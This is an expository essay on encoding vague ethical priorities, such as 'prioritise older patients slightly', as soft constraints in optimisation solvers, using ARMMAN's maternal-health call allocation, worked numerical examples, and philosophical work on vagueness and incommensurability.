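# Turning vague ethical priorities into soft constraints in optimisation

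## A priority added to an allocation problem

Many public programmes have less to hand out than people need, whether it is phone calls from a health worker, donor organs or places in a course. Some choose recipients with a solver, a computer program that searches for the allocation with the highest value of some measured benefit. The people in charge may also have priorities that this measure leaves out, such as giving a little more to patients who are older, poorer or far from a clinic. Putting such a priority into a form the solver can use takes some mathematics, but it also takes an ethical judgement about how much of the measured benefit to give up for it.

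*VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) introduces a method in which a language model writes small additions to a solver's objective. The final version was published in March 2026 in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence. In one example, a public health planner allocating phone calls among pregnant women adds the instruction "Prioritize elderly patients slightly more than younger patients ..." "Elderly" here refers to the upper end of the paper's age scale. The instruction clearly favours older patients and accepts some loss of short-term utility, but "slightly" and "marginally" don't specify how much priority to add or how much utility can be lost.

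### The programme behind the example

The setting is a real service run by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that works on maternal and child health. ARMMAN has sent free recorded voice messages to women's phones since 2013, according to its *mMITRA* page. Women enrol during pregnancy and get advice timed to the stage of the pregnancy or the age of the child. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of them live below the World Bank's international poverty line and roughly 22 percent drop out within three months. *Making every call count* (Tambe and Taneja) uses a looser measure and reports that nearly half of 350,000 participants tended to stop listening after the first few weeks.

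To keep women in the programme, health workers phone some of them to encourage them to go on listening and to fix practical problems, such as messages that arrive at a bad time of day. There are far too few health workers to call everyone. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits*, put enrolment at any one time at 200,000 mothers and staff capacity at 1,000 calls a week, or one call a week for every 200 women. Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding impact of mobile health programs*, counted about 20,000 enrolments a month, so the staff could reach little more than a fifth of new enrollees even if they called nobody else.

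The limit on calls is a hard constraint, a condition that every acceptable solution must meet. A team that can make 1,000 calls cannot carry out a plan that requires 1,001, however well chosen the women are.

Within that limit, ARMMAN and its research partners had to define a good choice of women. They count a woman as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The solver assigns her a value of 1 for each week she is engaged and 0 for each week she is not. A rule that assigns a value to each state or action in this way is called a reward function. The task utility is the measured benefit that the solver was built to maximise, which here is the expected amount of engagement over time.

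SAHELI, the system that ARMMAN put into use in April 2022, treats each woman as a separate process that moves between engaged and not engaged from week to week, with probabilities that depend on whether a health worker calls her. This model is called a restless multi-armed bandit, "restless" because the women's states keep changing even when nobody calls them. Finding the exact best plan for thousands of such processes would take too much computation, so SAHELI uses a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. For each woman, it computes the notional payment for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally attractive. A larger payment means that a call is worth more, so the women with the largest payments get that week's calls.

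The ranking seems to help. Verma and colleagues describe a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, in which calls chosen this way cut the loss of engagement by 32 percent compared with no calls. Calling women in rotation cut it by 5.2 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. In a direct comparison, the solver's advantage over rotation was 28.3 percent, but the statistical evidence was weaker (p = 0.098). A planner who wants to add a priority therefore has good reason to keep the existing objective. Engagement is only a proxy for health, but the same chapter gives some evidence that the two are correlated. In a later study, women the solver had picked for calls scored higher on continuing to take calcium after the birth than comparable women who got no calls (0.306 against 0.244).

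The default allocation is the one the solver produces when it maximises only task utility. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes ARMMAN's default as valuing all women equally. This does not give every group an equal share of the calls, because calls go where they have the most effect, and some groups respond to them more than others do.

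ARMMAN wanted its calls to favour women with lower incomes and less education. This was a priority in the sense of giving some people more weight than task utility alone would, but the reward function had no term for income or education. Verma and colleagues later found that the calls had leaned the intended way anyway, as women with very little or no formal education made up 5.5 percent of those called, against 2.8 percent of those enrolled. Nothing in the objective guaranteed this, and Behari and colleagues describe shifting calls towards particular disadvantaged groups as a persistent difficulty for ARMMAN, for instance when the programme moves into a new region.

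Part of the difficulty is that planners can say what they want for a population, but the solver needs a value for each woman in each state. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) points out that no human can know who most deserves a call among so many women.

### A small example with fixed numbers

Xiong and Tambe tested their method on a simulated population of 800 mothers and published the odds for every type of mother. The example below uses those odds but covers a single round instead of fifty weeks, so that a reader can check the arithmetic by hand. Its results are not from their paper.

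Suppose that 800 patients have all stopped engaging, and that the staff can make 400 calls. In the paper's reward function an engaged patient is worth 0.8 per round and a disengaged one 0.2, so bringing a patient back is worth the difference, 0.6. The value of a call is then

gain = 0.6 × (chance of being engaged next round with a call − chance without one).

A younger patient with more schooling and a high income has a 0.10 chance of being engaged next round without a call and a 0.75 chance with one. The rise is 0.65, and the gain is 0.39. For a younger patient with the same schooling but a low income, a call raises the chance from 0.20 to 0.85, which is the same increase. Income never changes how much a call adds, so the paper's eight types of 100 mothers each can be treated as four groups of 200.

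| Group | Patients | Rise in chance of being engaged | Gain per call | Calls in the default allocation | Task utility from those calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, more schooling | 200 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 200 | 78 |
| Older, more schooling | 200 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 200 | 66 |
| Younger, less schooling | 200 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Older, less schooling | 200 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 800 | | | 400 | 144 |

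The solver must pick at most 400 patients to maximise their total gain. One patient's call doesn't affect another patient's odds, so the solver can rank patients by gain and go down the list until the calls run out. With only one round to plan for, Whittle's notional payment equals the gain. The calls go to every patient with more schooling and to no one else. The total gain is 144 compared with making no calls. Dividing by 0.6 gives an expected 240 additional patients engaging next round.

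The older share, the fraction of all calls that go to older patients, is 50 percent. This matches their share of the population only because the budget happens to be 400 calls, so the planner may still have something to correct. At either level of schooling the solver puts younger patients first, and with 300 calls the older share would fall to a third.

The example covers only one round, so it omits the later weeks in which a patient who has come back may stay or disengage again. It starts with everyone disengaged because, among engaged patients with more schooling, income alters the effect of a call. Its share for older mothers is still fairly close to that in the full simulation, where one logged run has a baseline of 47.6 percent. The odds describe an invented population, and the default gives no calls to the women with the least education, although ARMMAN's real calls went disproportionately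 to them.

The planner now wants a larger share of calls to go to older patients, so the solver must move calls from younger patients to older ones. The only younger patients with calls are those with more schooling, and the only older patients without calls are those with less. Each call moved therefore reduces the expected number of engaged patients by 0.39 − 0.24 = 0.15. In this example, raising the older share by one percentage point takes four such moves, which reduces the expected number by 0.6, or about one patient.

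Some allocations give up benefit without advancing the planner's priority. If the staff made 100 calls to each of the four groups, the older share would again be 50 percent, but the total benefit would be 18 units lower, at 126. An allocation is Pareto-optimal when no other feasible one is better on one goal without being worse on another. (Xiong and Tambe leave the "better on one goal" condition out of their formula, although their proof includes it. Taken literally, the formula would rule out every allocation, since each is at least as good as itself.) If a higher older share always counts as better, the Pareto-optimal allocations here are the default, the default with one call moved, with two calls moved, and so on up to 200. With 200 moved, every older patient has a call, no younger patient does, and the total is 114. Efficiency alone doesn't rank these 201 allocations.

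### Why planners keep the wish soft

The planner could require that at least 60 percent of calls go to older patients. The solver would then move 40 calls and return an allocation worth 138. Xiong and Tambe argue against expressing the priority as a hard constraint like this one. They treat it as a soft constraint, a condition that the solver may violate for a penalty, or satisfy only as far as other goals allow.

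Their main reason is feasibility, since a strict rule that can be met one week may be impossible to meet the next. Suppose that only 200 of the 800 patients are older. If the staff use all 400 calls, at most 50 percent can go to older patients, so the 60 percent rule cannot be met. If the rule permits unused calls, the outcome is arguably worse, because the solver can satisfy it by ringing only 333 patients and leaving 67 calls unmade, which no planner who asked for a slight priority would have intended.

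Rules can also conflict with each other. Suppose a colleague, worried about the younger patients, adds a guarantee that at least half of them get a call. In the original population of 400 younger and 400 older patients, this guarantee and the 60 percent rule are each easy to meet alone. Together they require 200 calls to younger patients and 240 to older ones, but only 400 calls are available. If the rules were soft constraints, the solver would still return an allocation that fell short on one or both, and the managers could argue about the shortfall.

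Under the 60 percent rule, the planner also sees only one allocation. She doesn't learn that the rule reduced task utility by 6 units, or that limits of 55 and 65 percent would have reduced it by 3 and 9. Somebody who accepts only a "marginal" loss presumably wants to know that. This objection to hard rules is weaker than the one about feasibility, because she can find these losses by running the solver again with other limits, if she thinks to do so.

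Ethical rules can also be hard constraints. Xiong and colleagues note that organisers might allow each person only one call so that everyone is treated equally, and in their model that limit is as strict as the weekly budget. ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion for its message service, so the solver cannot use them. A slight preference for older patients sets no such fixed limit, because it means giving up some task utility while still treating that utility as important.

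Xiong and Tambe formalise the problem as two goals, maximising task utility and minimising the distance between the actual mix of people served and the planner's preferred mix. They acknowledge that planners rarely state their preferred mix in numbers, and that the distance is ill-defined unless they do.

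## What "prioritise older patients slightly" leaves open

Somebody has to settle at least six things before a solver can act on the planner's instruction. The table gives two readings of each and shows how many of the 400 calls in the running example would move from the younger half of patients to the older half.

| Left open | One reading | Calls moved | Another reading | Calls moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
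| Who is older | Raise the older half's share of calls by five points | 20 | Raise the oldest quarter's share by five points | 0 |
| What should increase | Older patients get at least half the calls | 0 | Older patients get at least half the benefit | 20 |
| Compared with what | At least their share of the population | 0 | Five points above the default allocation | 20 |
| How much "slightly" is | One percentage point | 4 | Ten percentage points | 40 |
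| How large a "marginal" loss is | 1 percent of the benefit from calls | 9 | 1 percent of all task utility | 25 |
| What happens when it meets another priority (less schooling) | Extra value only for patients with both features | 0 | Extra value for each feature | 200 |

### Which patients count as older

The zero in the first row depends on which patients lose calls. Suppose the oldest quarter is spread evenly over the two levels of schooling, so that 100 of them already have calls and 100 do not. To give this group 20 more calls, the solver drops the patients whose calls achieve least. These are the moderately old patients with more schooling, whose calls achieve 0.33 each, compared with 0.39 for the younger patients who have calls. A narrow definition of "older" therefore moves calls from moderately old patients to the oldest, and the younger half loses none.

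The planner could also drop the cut-off and let the value of a call rise with each year of age. Among younger patients with the same schooling, the solver would then take calls away from the youngest first, whereas under a cut-off it treats a 19-year-old and a 29-year-old alike.

Researchers run into the same gap when they test systems that take such instructions. In *Balancing Act* (2024), Verma, Boehmer and colleagues had a language model write 20 candidate reward functions for each request, for example to favour women with a low income and a high age, and a separate component picked one. The data came from ARMMAN's records, with simulated effects for the calls. To score the outcome, the researchers had to decide which women had a "low" income, because the request didn't define it. They assumed that "low" and "high" meant the most extreme value of each feature. Their age data has five bands,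 so a woman counted as old only from 51. In one simulated allocation in the paper, women aged 51 to 60 account for about 1 percent of all engagement, and women over 30 account for 37 percent.

Verma and colleagues also scored the same systems with "low" and "high" widened to cover the two or three most extreme values. One of their best versions raised the favoured groups' engagement by 21.5 percent under the narrow reading and by 10.6 percent with two values, but lowered it by 3.4 percent with three. These figures add the two groups' changes together. They describe the trends as very similar, which is fair as a comparison with rival systems, since those did worse under all three readings. But whether the favoured groups gained at all depends on what "low" and "high" mean.

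For their artificial data, they let the language model decide how many bands "low" covered. One of the resulting functions gave extra value to the lowest band and half as much to the next. Another counted only the lowest band. In simulation, the first function produced 113 units of engagement in the lowest band and 137 in the next, while the second produced 178 and 55.

### The other open parameters

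Xiong and Tambe measure a preference by the mix of people served, while Verma and colleagues take "prioritise" to mean raising the benefit a group gets. In the running example's default allocation, older patients get half the calls but only 46 percent of the benefit. The solver has to move 20 calls to older patients before they get half the benefit. If the planner wants older patients to wait less, the staff can ring the same 400 people and start with the older ones, which doesn't reduce the total benefit in a one-round example.

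The default older share already matches the population, so a change is required only if the comparison is with the default. Xiong and Tambe's prompt uses two comparisons, telling the language model to raise a group's share above the baseline and towards a 50 percent target. Both call for an increase from the 47.6 percent baseline in their logged run, but if the baseline is 50 percent, only the first does. A comparison with need would require a measure of need. If need means the chance of staying disengaged without a call, it is the same for both age groups under the published odds, so allocating calls in proportion to need would again leave the older share at half.

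A figure for either "slightly" or "marginally" implies a figure for the other, because each percentage point added to the older share lowers task utility by 0.6 units. A planner cannot raise the share by ten points and lose only 1 percent of the benefit from calls, because ten points would lower utility by 6 units and 1 percent of the benefit is 1.44. She also has to say what the percentage is a percentage of. Calls add 144 units, but total task utility in the round is 376, since some patients return unprompted and even a disengaged patient counts for 0.2. Losing 1 percent of the total would allow 25 calls to be moved instead of 9. Her wording also covers only short-term utility, which leaves open what she would give up over a fifty-week programme.

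Suppose a colleague adds "and patients with less schooling". Verma and colleagues give two ways to write such a request as a reward function. One gives value only to people with both features, and the other adds a unit for each feature. In the running example, let the extra value be 0.10 a call. If only patients with both features get it, older patients with less schooling rise to 0.34 and take all the calls that had gone to older patients with more schooling, who stay at 0.33. If each feature adds 0.10, older patients get all 400 calls. That is more than a slight priority, although 0.10 looks modest and both readings of "and" are ordinary English.

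A planner may leave these things open because her words are vague, she has not made up her mind, the goods at stake cannot be ranked precisely, or the priority comes from several people who disagree. The modeller's best response depends on which of these reasons applies.

### Vague words

Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. It distinguishes this from ambiguity, where an expression has too many meanings, and from generality, where the meaning is exact but unspecific. In one example, an invented word, "nice", applies to numbers above 15, does not apply to those below 13, and is undefined for the few in between. "Older" is vague in much the same way. A woman of 55 is older and a girl of 16 is not, but no fact about English settles whether a woman of 33 is. "Prioritise" looks more like an ambiguous word, since it can mean serving someone sooner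 or giving her more, so the modeller should ask which the planner meant.

On Fine's account, which philosophers call supervaluation, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words fully precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the planner has said that she wants more than the default, and that acceptable readings of "slightly more" start somewhere between 51 and 53 percent of calls and stop somewhere between 57 and 65 (the figures are invented). Giving older patients 55 percent of calls then satisfies her instruction on every reading, 62 percent satisfies it on some, and 80 percent on none. The modeller may adopt any of these precise readings, but it is better to look for an allocation that satisfies them all.

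Fine also argues that the reading we choose for one vague word limits the readings we can choose for related words. Suppose a blob is on the border between pink and red and is also a borderline case of "small". It is false that the blob is pink and red, because no acceptable reading makes it both, but it is indefinite whether the blob is pink and small. Fine calls such links penumbral connections and uses them against theories that only add "indefinite" as a third truth value. In those theories, the value of an "and" sentence depends only on the values of its parts. The parts here are all indefinite, so both sentences must get the same value. The widest readings that Verma and colleagues tested violate a connection of this kind, because the three lowest and the three highest of five age bands both include women aged 31 to 40, who would be young in one request and old in another.

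Timothy Williamson defends the rival epistemic view, that "older" has an exact boundary that nobody can know. The boundary depends on how people use the word, in ways too intricate to trace, so anyone who placed it correctly would do so by luck. A modeller who sets the cut-off at 35 instead of 36 is making a decision if Fine is right, but a guess that may be wrong if Williamson is. This makes little practical difference to her, because neither theory gives her a method for finding the best cut-off, and both give her a reason to choose an allocation well outside the range where the cut-off is in doubt.

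### A planner who has not decided

A planner can understand "slightly" and still not have decided how much priority to give older patients, so studying the word won't settle the amount. She may never have seen what would be lost by giving them a larger share. The modeller should show her that raising older patients' share by ten points means ten fewer engaged patients, and then ask again.

Xiong and Tambe allow for something like this. Each run of their method produces one trade-off, and a planner who dislikes it can say which way to shift it and run the method again. They plot two runs from the same starting allocation, one ending with higher task utility and the other closer to the preferred mix. But because the language model supplies a number on the first run, a planner who finds the result tolerable may never notice that she had a decision to make.

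### Values that resist ranking

Asking more questions may not help if the goods themselves cannot be ranked precisely. In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz call two options incommensurable when neither is determinately better and they are not equally good. The usual test, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is to improve one option slightly.

Suppose that Plan A is the default, with 240 additional engaged patients and an older share of 50 percent. Plan B has 230 additional patients and an older share of 60 percent. The planner thinks hard and finds neither plan better. To learn whether she regards them as equally good, the modeller can proceed as follows:

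1. Improve Plan A by one patient, to 241, and leave the older share at 50 percent. The improved plan is clearly better than Plan A.
2. If Plans A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. The improved plan would therefore beat Plan B.
3. Ask her to compare the improved plan with Plan B. If she was indifferent, the extra patient breaks the tie and she takes the improved plan. If she still finds neither better, Plans A and B were not equally good in her eyes.

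The last answer rules out indifference, but it doesn't show how the two options relate. She may just be unsure. Raz takes such a result to mean that the options cannot be compared. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that options can also be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

*Parity and Comparability* sets out her case in three steps: the options do not stand in any of the three usual relations, they are still comparable, and vagueness doesn't explain this. The argument for comparability uses a chain of small changes. A plan with a 60 percent older share and only 100 additional patients would plainly be worse than the default, so those two are comparable. If we add patients one at a time, and no single patient can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Plan B, with 230, is also comparable with the default. Elson (2014),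 in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chain relies on the vagueness of "comparable". It resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, although removing enough of them does.

Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, thinks no fourth relation is needed, because it is vague which plan is better. Plan A is better on some acceptable ways of sharpening "better", and Plan B is better on others. He once supported this with a "collapsing principle": if it is false that A is better than B, but not false that B is better than A, then it is true that B is better than A.

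Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, argues that the principle is either false or empty. Broome retells one of his counterexamples, in which a traveller prefers large countries to all others but doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so the principle implies that France is definitely a better destination than Ireland. That is true only if France is definitely large. A parallel comparison with China implies that France is definitely not large. Broome now accepts that the principle is not true in every case. The dispute continues without the principle. Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, defends the vagueness view on other grounds, while Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, offers a formal model that allows for both incommensurability and vagueness.

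The argument Broome now prefers involves two successive choices, and it also applies to the planner. On Monday she gives up Plan A, with its 240 patients, for Plan B. On Wednesday she gives up Plan B for the default plan, which by then would bring back only 235 patients. Neither choice looks wrong by itself, but she ends up with 235 patients when she could have had 240 with the same share of older patients. If it is only vague which plan is better, then she made a mistake on every sharpening, because either Plan A was better than Plan B or Plan B was better than the reduced default. Broome finds no equally good explanation of what went wrong if the plans are incommensurable in some way other than vagueness. Whether or not he is right, a modeller has reason to write down the reading in use and keep it the same from round to round.

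If the planner's answers repeatedly fail the small-improvement test, the modeller can keep a set of weights and count one plan as better than another only when every weight in the set ranks it higher. This fits Broome's account if each weight is treated as one sharpening. It fits Chang's less well, because Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals of value cannot represent parity.

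### Several people who disagree

Two managers can set exact but different targets, such as 52 and 65 percent of calls for older patients. The modeller then needs a rule for combining them. Verma and colleagues take such a rule from social choice, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. They treat each clause of a request as a voter with a score for every candidate reward function, and they suggest extending the method to requests from several users.

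The user of their system chooses how to combine the scores. The utilitarian rule picks the highest sum, the Nash rule the highest product, and the egalitarian rule the candidate whose lowest score is highest. All of them are cases of one formula for n scores,

f = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

with p at 1 for the utilitarian rule, approaching 0 for Nash and approaching minus infinity for the egalitarian rule. As p falls, the lowest score counts for more.

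Suppose that the first of the two managers scores three plans 10, 7 and 5, and the second scores them 2, 4 and 5. The utilitarian rule picks the first plan, the Nash rule the second, and the egalitarian rule the third. The scale of the scores matters too. If the second manager doubled all his scores, the utilitarian and egalitarian choices would change, but the Nash choice would not. In their simulator-based version, Verma and colleagues put the scores on a common scale by measuring each as a proportional change from the default allocation. With human voters, somebody would still have to decide whether a given change matters equally to both.

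### Whether the modeller can just pick a number

Picking a number for a vague word is largely reasonable, because the solver needs one and 55 percent is as good as 56. Fine holds that a linguistic decision can close the gaps that vagueness leaves, as long as it extends the word's meaning without changing it. Picking a number is harder to justify when the planner is undecided or two managers disagree, because the modeller then makes the planner's decision for her or takes one manager's side.

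Some choices don't fit any acceptable reading of even a vague instruction. An older share of 100 percent gives up 21 percent of the benefit from calls, which is not marginal in any sense of the word. Verma and colleagues show a language model's response to a prompt to favour young mothers by age. The function it wrote rewards engagement only among women whose schooling ended between the sixth and ninth grades. A solver could run this function without error, but it has nothing to do with age.

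A bonus that sounds slight can also be too small to give a planner any change from the default. In the running example, adding 0.02 to the value of calling each older patient moves no calls, because the patients who would swap places differ in value by 0.15.

Acceptable values can also have very different effects. One percentage point and ten are both fair readings of "slightly", but 36 younger patients who would keep their calls at one point would lose them at ten.

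## Writing the priority as a weight or a penalty

Once the planner has decided what the priority means, the modeller writes it into the solver's objective. The modeller can raise the value of calling an older patient, by a fixed amount or by a percentage, or leave those values alone and subtract a penalty when the allocation misses a target. The table shows four formulas and their effects in the running example, where the default gives older patients 200 of the 400 calls and the calls add 144 units of task utility.

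| Form | Change to the objective | Setting | Calls to older patients | Task utility from calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Add b for each call to an older patient | b = 0.14 | 200 | 144 |
| | | b = 0.16 | 400 | 114 |
| Multiplier | Multiply each older patient's gain by k | k = 1.60 | 200 | 144 |
| | | k = 1.65 | 400 | 114 |
| Quadratic penalty | Subtract m(s − 0.55)², where s is the older share | m = 500 | 200 | 144 |
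| | | m = 1000 | 208 | 142.8 |
| | | m = 3000 | 216 | 141.6 |
| Exact penalty | Subtract p for each call to older patients short of 220 | p = 0.14 | 200 | 144 |
| | | p = 0.16 | 220 | 141 |

### Bonuses and multipliers

With a bonus of b, a call to an older patient with less schooling counts for 0.24 + b. She gets the call if this exceeds 0.39, the value of calling the younger patient she would replace. A bonus below 0.15 changes nothing. Above 0.15, every possible swap is worth making, so all 400 calls go to older patients and the benefit falls from 144 to 114. At exactly 0.15, all 201 Pareto-optimal allocations have the same total, and the result depends on how the program breaks ties.

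Multiplying older patients' weight by k has the same effect at a different threshold. The swap is worthwhile once 0.24k exceeds 0.39, which happens when k passes 1.625. Giving older patients 10, 20 or 50 percent extra weight therefore changes nothing, but at 65 percent every younger patient loses her call.

The two forms differ in how they treat a call that achieves little. Suppose an older patient will start listening again whether or not anyone rings her, so the gain from calling her is zero. A bonus of 0.16 makes that call worth 0.16, but a multiplier leaves it at zero. The bonus therefore suits a planner who thinks older patients should get more contact, and the multiplier suits one who thinks benefits to them matter more.

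A bonus also depends on the units of task utility. If the modeller switched from values of 0.8 and 0.2 for engaged and disengaged patients to ARMMAN's 1 and 0, the bonus needed to move any calls would rise from 0.15 to 0.25, while the multiplier would stay at 1.625. The effect of a bonus also depends on what the modeller attaches it to. On the original scale, adding 0.375 for each older patient who is engaged, rather than for each one called, is equivalent to the multiplier of 1.625, because the bonus then scales with the effect of the call.

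### Why the allocation jumps

Let x be the number of calls moved from younger to older patients, anywhere from 0 to 200. Each move costs 0.15 and earns the bonus, so compared with the default the total changes by

(b − 0.15) × x.

For any fixed b this is a straight line in x, so it is highest at one end. If one swap is worth making, so are the other 199, because each involves the same trade-off.

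The same thing happens in larger problems. When the objective and the constraints are all linear, the feasible solutions form a shape with flat sides, and the solver can always find a best solution at a corner. As the modeller raises the weight on a goal, the solution stays at one corner for a while and then jumps to another. If there are many corners close together, the jumps may be too small to notice, but the running example has no corner between an older share of 50 percent and one of 100 percent.

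Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that decision problems with many steps also have this geometry if the plans may use chance. They illustrate the difficulty with two actions, one worth 0.2 on the first goal and 0.8 on the second, and the other worth 0.8 and 0.2. By choosing between them at random, a decision-maker can get any compromise in between on average. But no choice of weights singles out a particular compromise, because equal weights give every mixture the same score and any other weights make one of the two actions score highest.

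Small bonuses can have small effects when patients differ more from one another. Suppose that the gains from calling people vary almost continuously, and that the solver calls everybody whose gain exceeds some cut-off. Let f_O be the number of older patients per unit of gain near that cut-off, and f_Y the number of younger ones. A small bonus b then works as follows:

1. The bonus lifts some older patients above the cut-off. There are now too many people for the available calls, so the cut-off has to rise by some amount d.
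2. Younger patients whose gains lie within d above the old cut-off lose their calls. There are f_Y × d of them.
3. An older patient now needs a gain of only the old cut-off plus d minus b. This adds f_O × (b − d) older patients.
4. The number of calls is fixed, so these two numbers must be equal, which gives d = b × f_O / (f_O + f_Y).

The number of calls moved is therefore

b × f_O f_Y / (f_O + f_Y).

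Suppose there are 400 older and 400 younger patients, and that in each group the gains run evenly from 0.10 to 0.50. Both densities are then 1,000 patients per unit of gain, and a bonus of 0.02 moves 10 of the 400 calls, which raises the older share by 2.5 percentage points. If the gains ran only from 0.28 to 0.32, both densities would be 10,000, and the same bonus would move 100 calls and raise the older share by 25 points. The average gain is 0.30 in both populations, so a modeller who looked only at averages would not predict the difference.

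The smaller density matters most. If hardly any older patients are near the cut-off, a bonus can move only a few calls, however many younger patients are there. The original example is an extreme case of the formula because nobody's gain lies between the four group values, so a bonus does nothing until a whole group of 200 crosses the cut-off together. The formula also covers multipliers, since near a cut-off of c a multiplier of k has about the same effect as a bonus of (k − 1) × c.

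In the smooth case, a small bonus causes a very small loss of task utility. The younger patients who lose calls and the older ones who gain them differ in value by b/2 on average, so the total loss is half the bonus times the number of calls moved. In the population with widely spread gains, a bonus of 0.02 reduces task utility by 0.1 units. Doubling the bonus to 0.04 would move twice as many calls and quadruple the loss. This is close to the slight priority at a marginal loss that the planner asked for, but it requires enough people near the cut-off who are almost equally good candidates for a call.

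The cut-off also moves with the budget. If the staff in the running example could make only 300 calls, the default would give 200 to younger patients with more schooling and 100 to older patients with more schooling. A bonus of 0.07 would reverse those numbers, raising the older share from one third to two thirds. With 400 calls, the same bonus changes nothing. A modeller who has tuned a bonus to give a slight priority therefore has to check it again when the number of calls changes, for example because a health worker leaves.

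Xiong and Tambe use small bonuses of this kind. In one logged run of their fifty-week simulation, older mothers' share rose from 47.6 to 53.3 percent with a bonus of 0.02 for them and a deduction of 0.01 for younger mothers. In the one-round example, those two adjustments together don't shift any calls.

### Penalties for missing a target

The modeller can avoid the jump by making the reward for each additional call shrink as the older share approaches a target. A quadratic penalty does this. With a target of 55 percent, the solver maximises

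144 − 60(s − 0.50) − m(s − 0.55)²

over older shares s of 50 percent or more. The 60 is the task utility that the programme would lose if the share rose by a full unit, at 0.6 for each percentage point. At the best share, a small further increase costs as much as it saves in penalty, so 60 = 2m(0.55 − s), and

s = 0.55 − 30/m.

For m up to 600 this gives 50 percent or less, and the solver keeps the default. It chooses 52 percent at m = 1000 and 54 percent at m = 3000. As m grows further, the share approaches the target but stays slightly short, because squaring a small miss makes its penalty tiny. At m = 1000, the penalty for falling one call short is 0.006, whereas moving the call worsens the rest of the objective by 0.15. Because calls come in whole numbers, the solver does reach the target of 220 once m exceeds 24,000.

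Neither 1000 nor 24,000 means much to a planner. The number also depends on the units of the share s, so an m of 1000 becomes 0.1 if s is in percentage points instead of fractions. The modeller would do better to show the planner the resulting allocations than to ask her for m.

A quadratic penalty also makes the problem harder to solve. The value of calling one older patient now depends on how many others get calls, so the solver can no longer give each patient a fixed value and pick the highest. Xiong and Tambe want to keep existing solvers, so they convert the penalty into a bonus proportional to its slope at the current mix of patients. They present the two problems as equivalent, but a solver using the bonus may not reach the allocation that the penalty favours. With m = 1000, the slope at the default is worth 0.25 a call. That exceeds 0.15, so the solver gives older patients all 400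 calls. Their share is now far above the target, so the bonus becomes a deduction of 2.25 and the next round gives all 400 calls to younger patients. If the modeller keeps recalculating the bonus like this, the allocation swings back and forth and never settles at 52 percent. Even at 52 percent, the slope gives a bonus of exactly 0.15, at which all the allocations from the default onwards tie. Moving only a few calls at a time before recalculating would avoid the swings.

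The formula also penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short, which a planner may not expect. If next month's default gave older patients 70 percent of calls, a large enough m would take calls away from them, even though she had asked to prioritise them. The modeller can prevent this by applying the penalty only below 55 percent.

The exact penalty in the table is one-sided in this way, with the same penalty p for every missing call. If p is below 0.15, the penalty for a missing call is smaller than the loss in the objective from moving one, so nothing changes. If p is above 0.15, the solver moves calls until it reaches 220, then stops because further calls to older patients don't reduce the penalty. Optimisers call such a penalty exact because a finite p is enough to meet the target in full. There is still a threshold, but crossing it now takes the solver to the planner's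 target instead of the end of the range.

The charge is the most task utility that the planner would give up to move one more call towards the target. A charge of 0.20 means that she would accept one fewer engaged patient for every three additional calls to older patients, because one engaged patient is worth 0.6. If the utility lost per moved call later rose to 0.25, the solver would abandon the target and go back to the default. With a quadratic penalty, the result would depend on m. At m = 3000 the older share would fall only from 54 to about 53 percent, but at m = 1000 it would return to 50. Which response is better depends on whether the planner wants to meet the 55 percent target in full unless too much utility is lost per call, or only wants to move the share towards it.

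Penalties on missed targets have a long history in operations research. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed goal programming in the 1950s and early 1960s, as a way of handling several targets that a plan might not be able to meet together. The modeller adds two variables that cannot be negative, one for the shortfall and one for the excess:

calls to older patients + shortfall − excess = 220.

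The solver then subtracts p times the shortfall from the objective. The problem is linear, so an ordinary linear solver can handle it even though the penalty has a kink at 220. The method works because the objective penalises the shortfall. If it rewarded the shortfall, the solver could increase the shortfall and the excess together without limit, without changing any calls.

### Which compromises a weighted sum can find

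A bonus combines the goals in a weighted sum. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a monograph on planning under uncertainty, describes weighted sums as by far the most popular way to combine several goals in sequential decision problems. Because they are so widely used, it is important to know which solutions they leave out.

Suppose that the staff's rota allows only three plans:

| Plan | Task utility from calls | Older share |
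|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 144 | 50% |
| Middle | 125 | 75% |
| Older first | 114 | 100% |

All three plans are Pareto-optimal. If each percentage point of older share is worth w units of task utility, the middle plan beats the efficient one only when w is above 0.76, because it gains 25 points and loses 19 units. It beats the plan that puts older patients first only when w is below 0.44, because it gains 11 units and loses 25 points. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a planner who tried every weight would never find the middle plan. The solver chooses the efficient plan when w is below 0.6 and the older-first plan when w is above 0.6.

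If we plot the plans with one goal on each axis, the middle plan lies below the straight line between the other two. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, examine weighted sums as a standard technique for tracing the Pareto-optimal solutions. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, argue that the limitation is fundamental for systems that learn by trial and error, and recommend building systems that produce a set of solutions for people to choose from.

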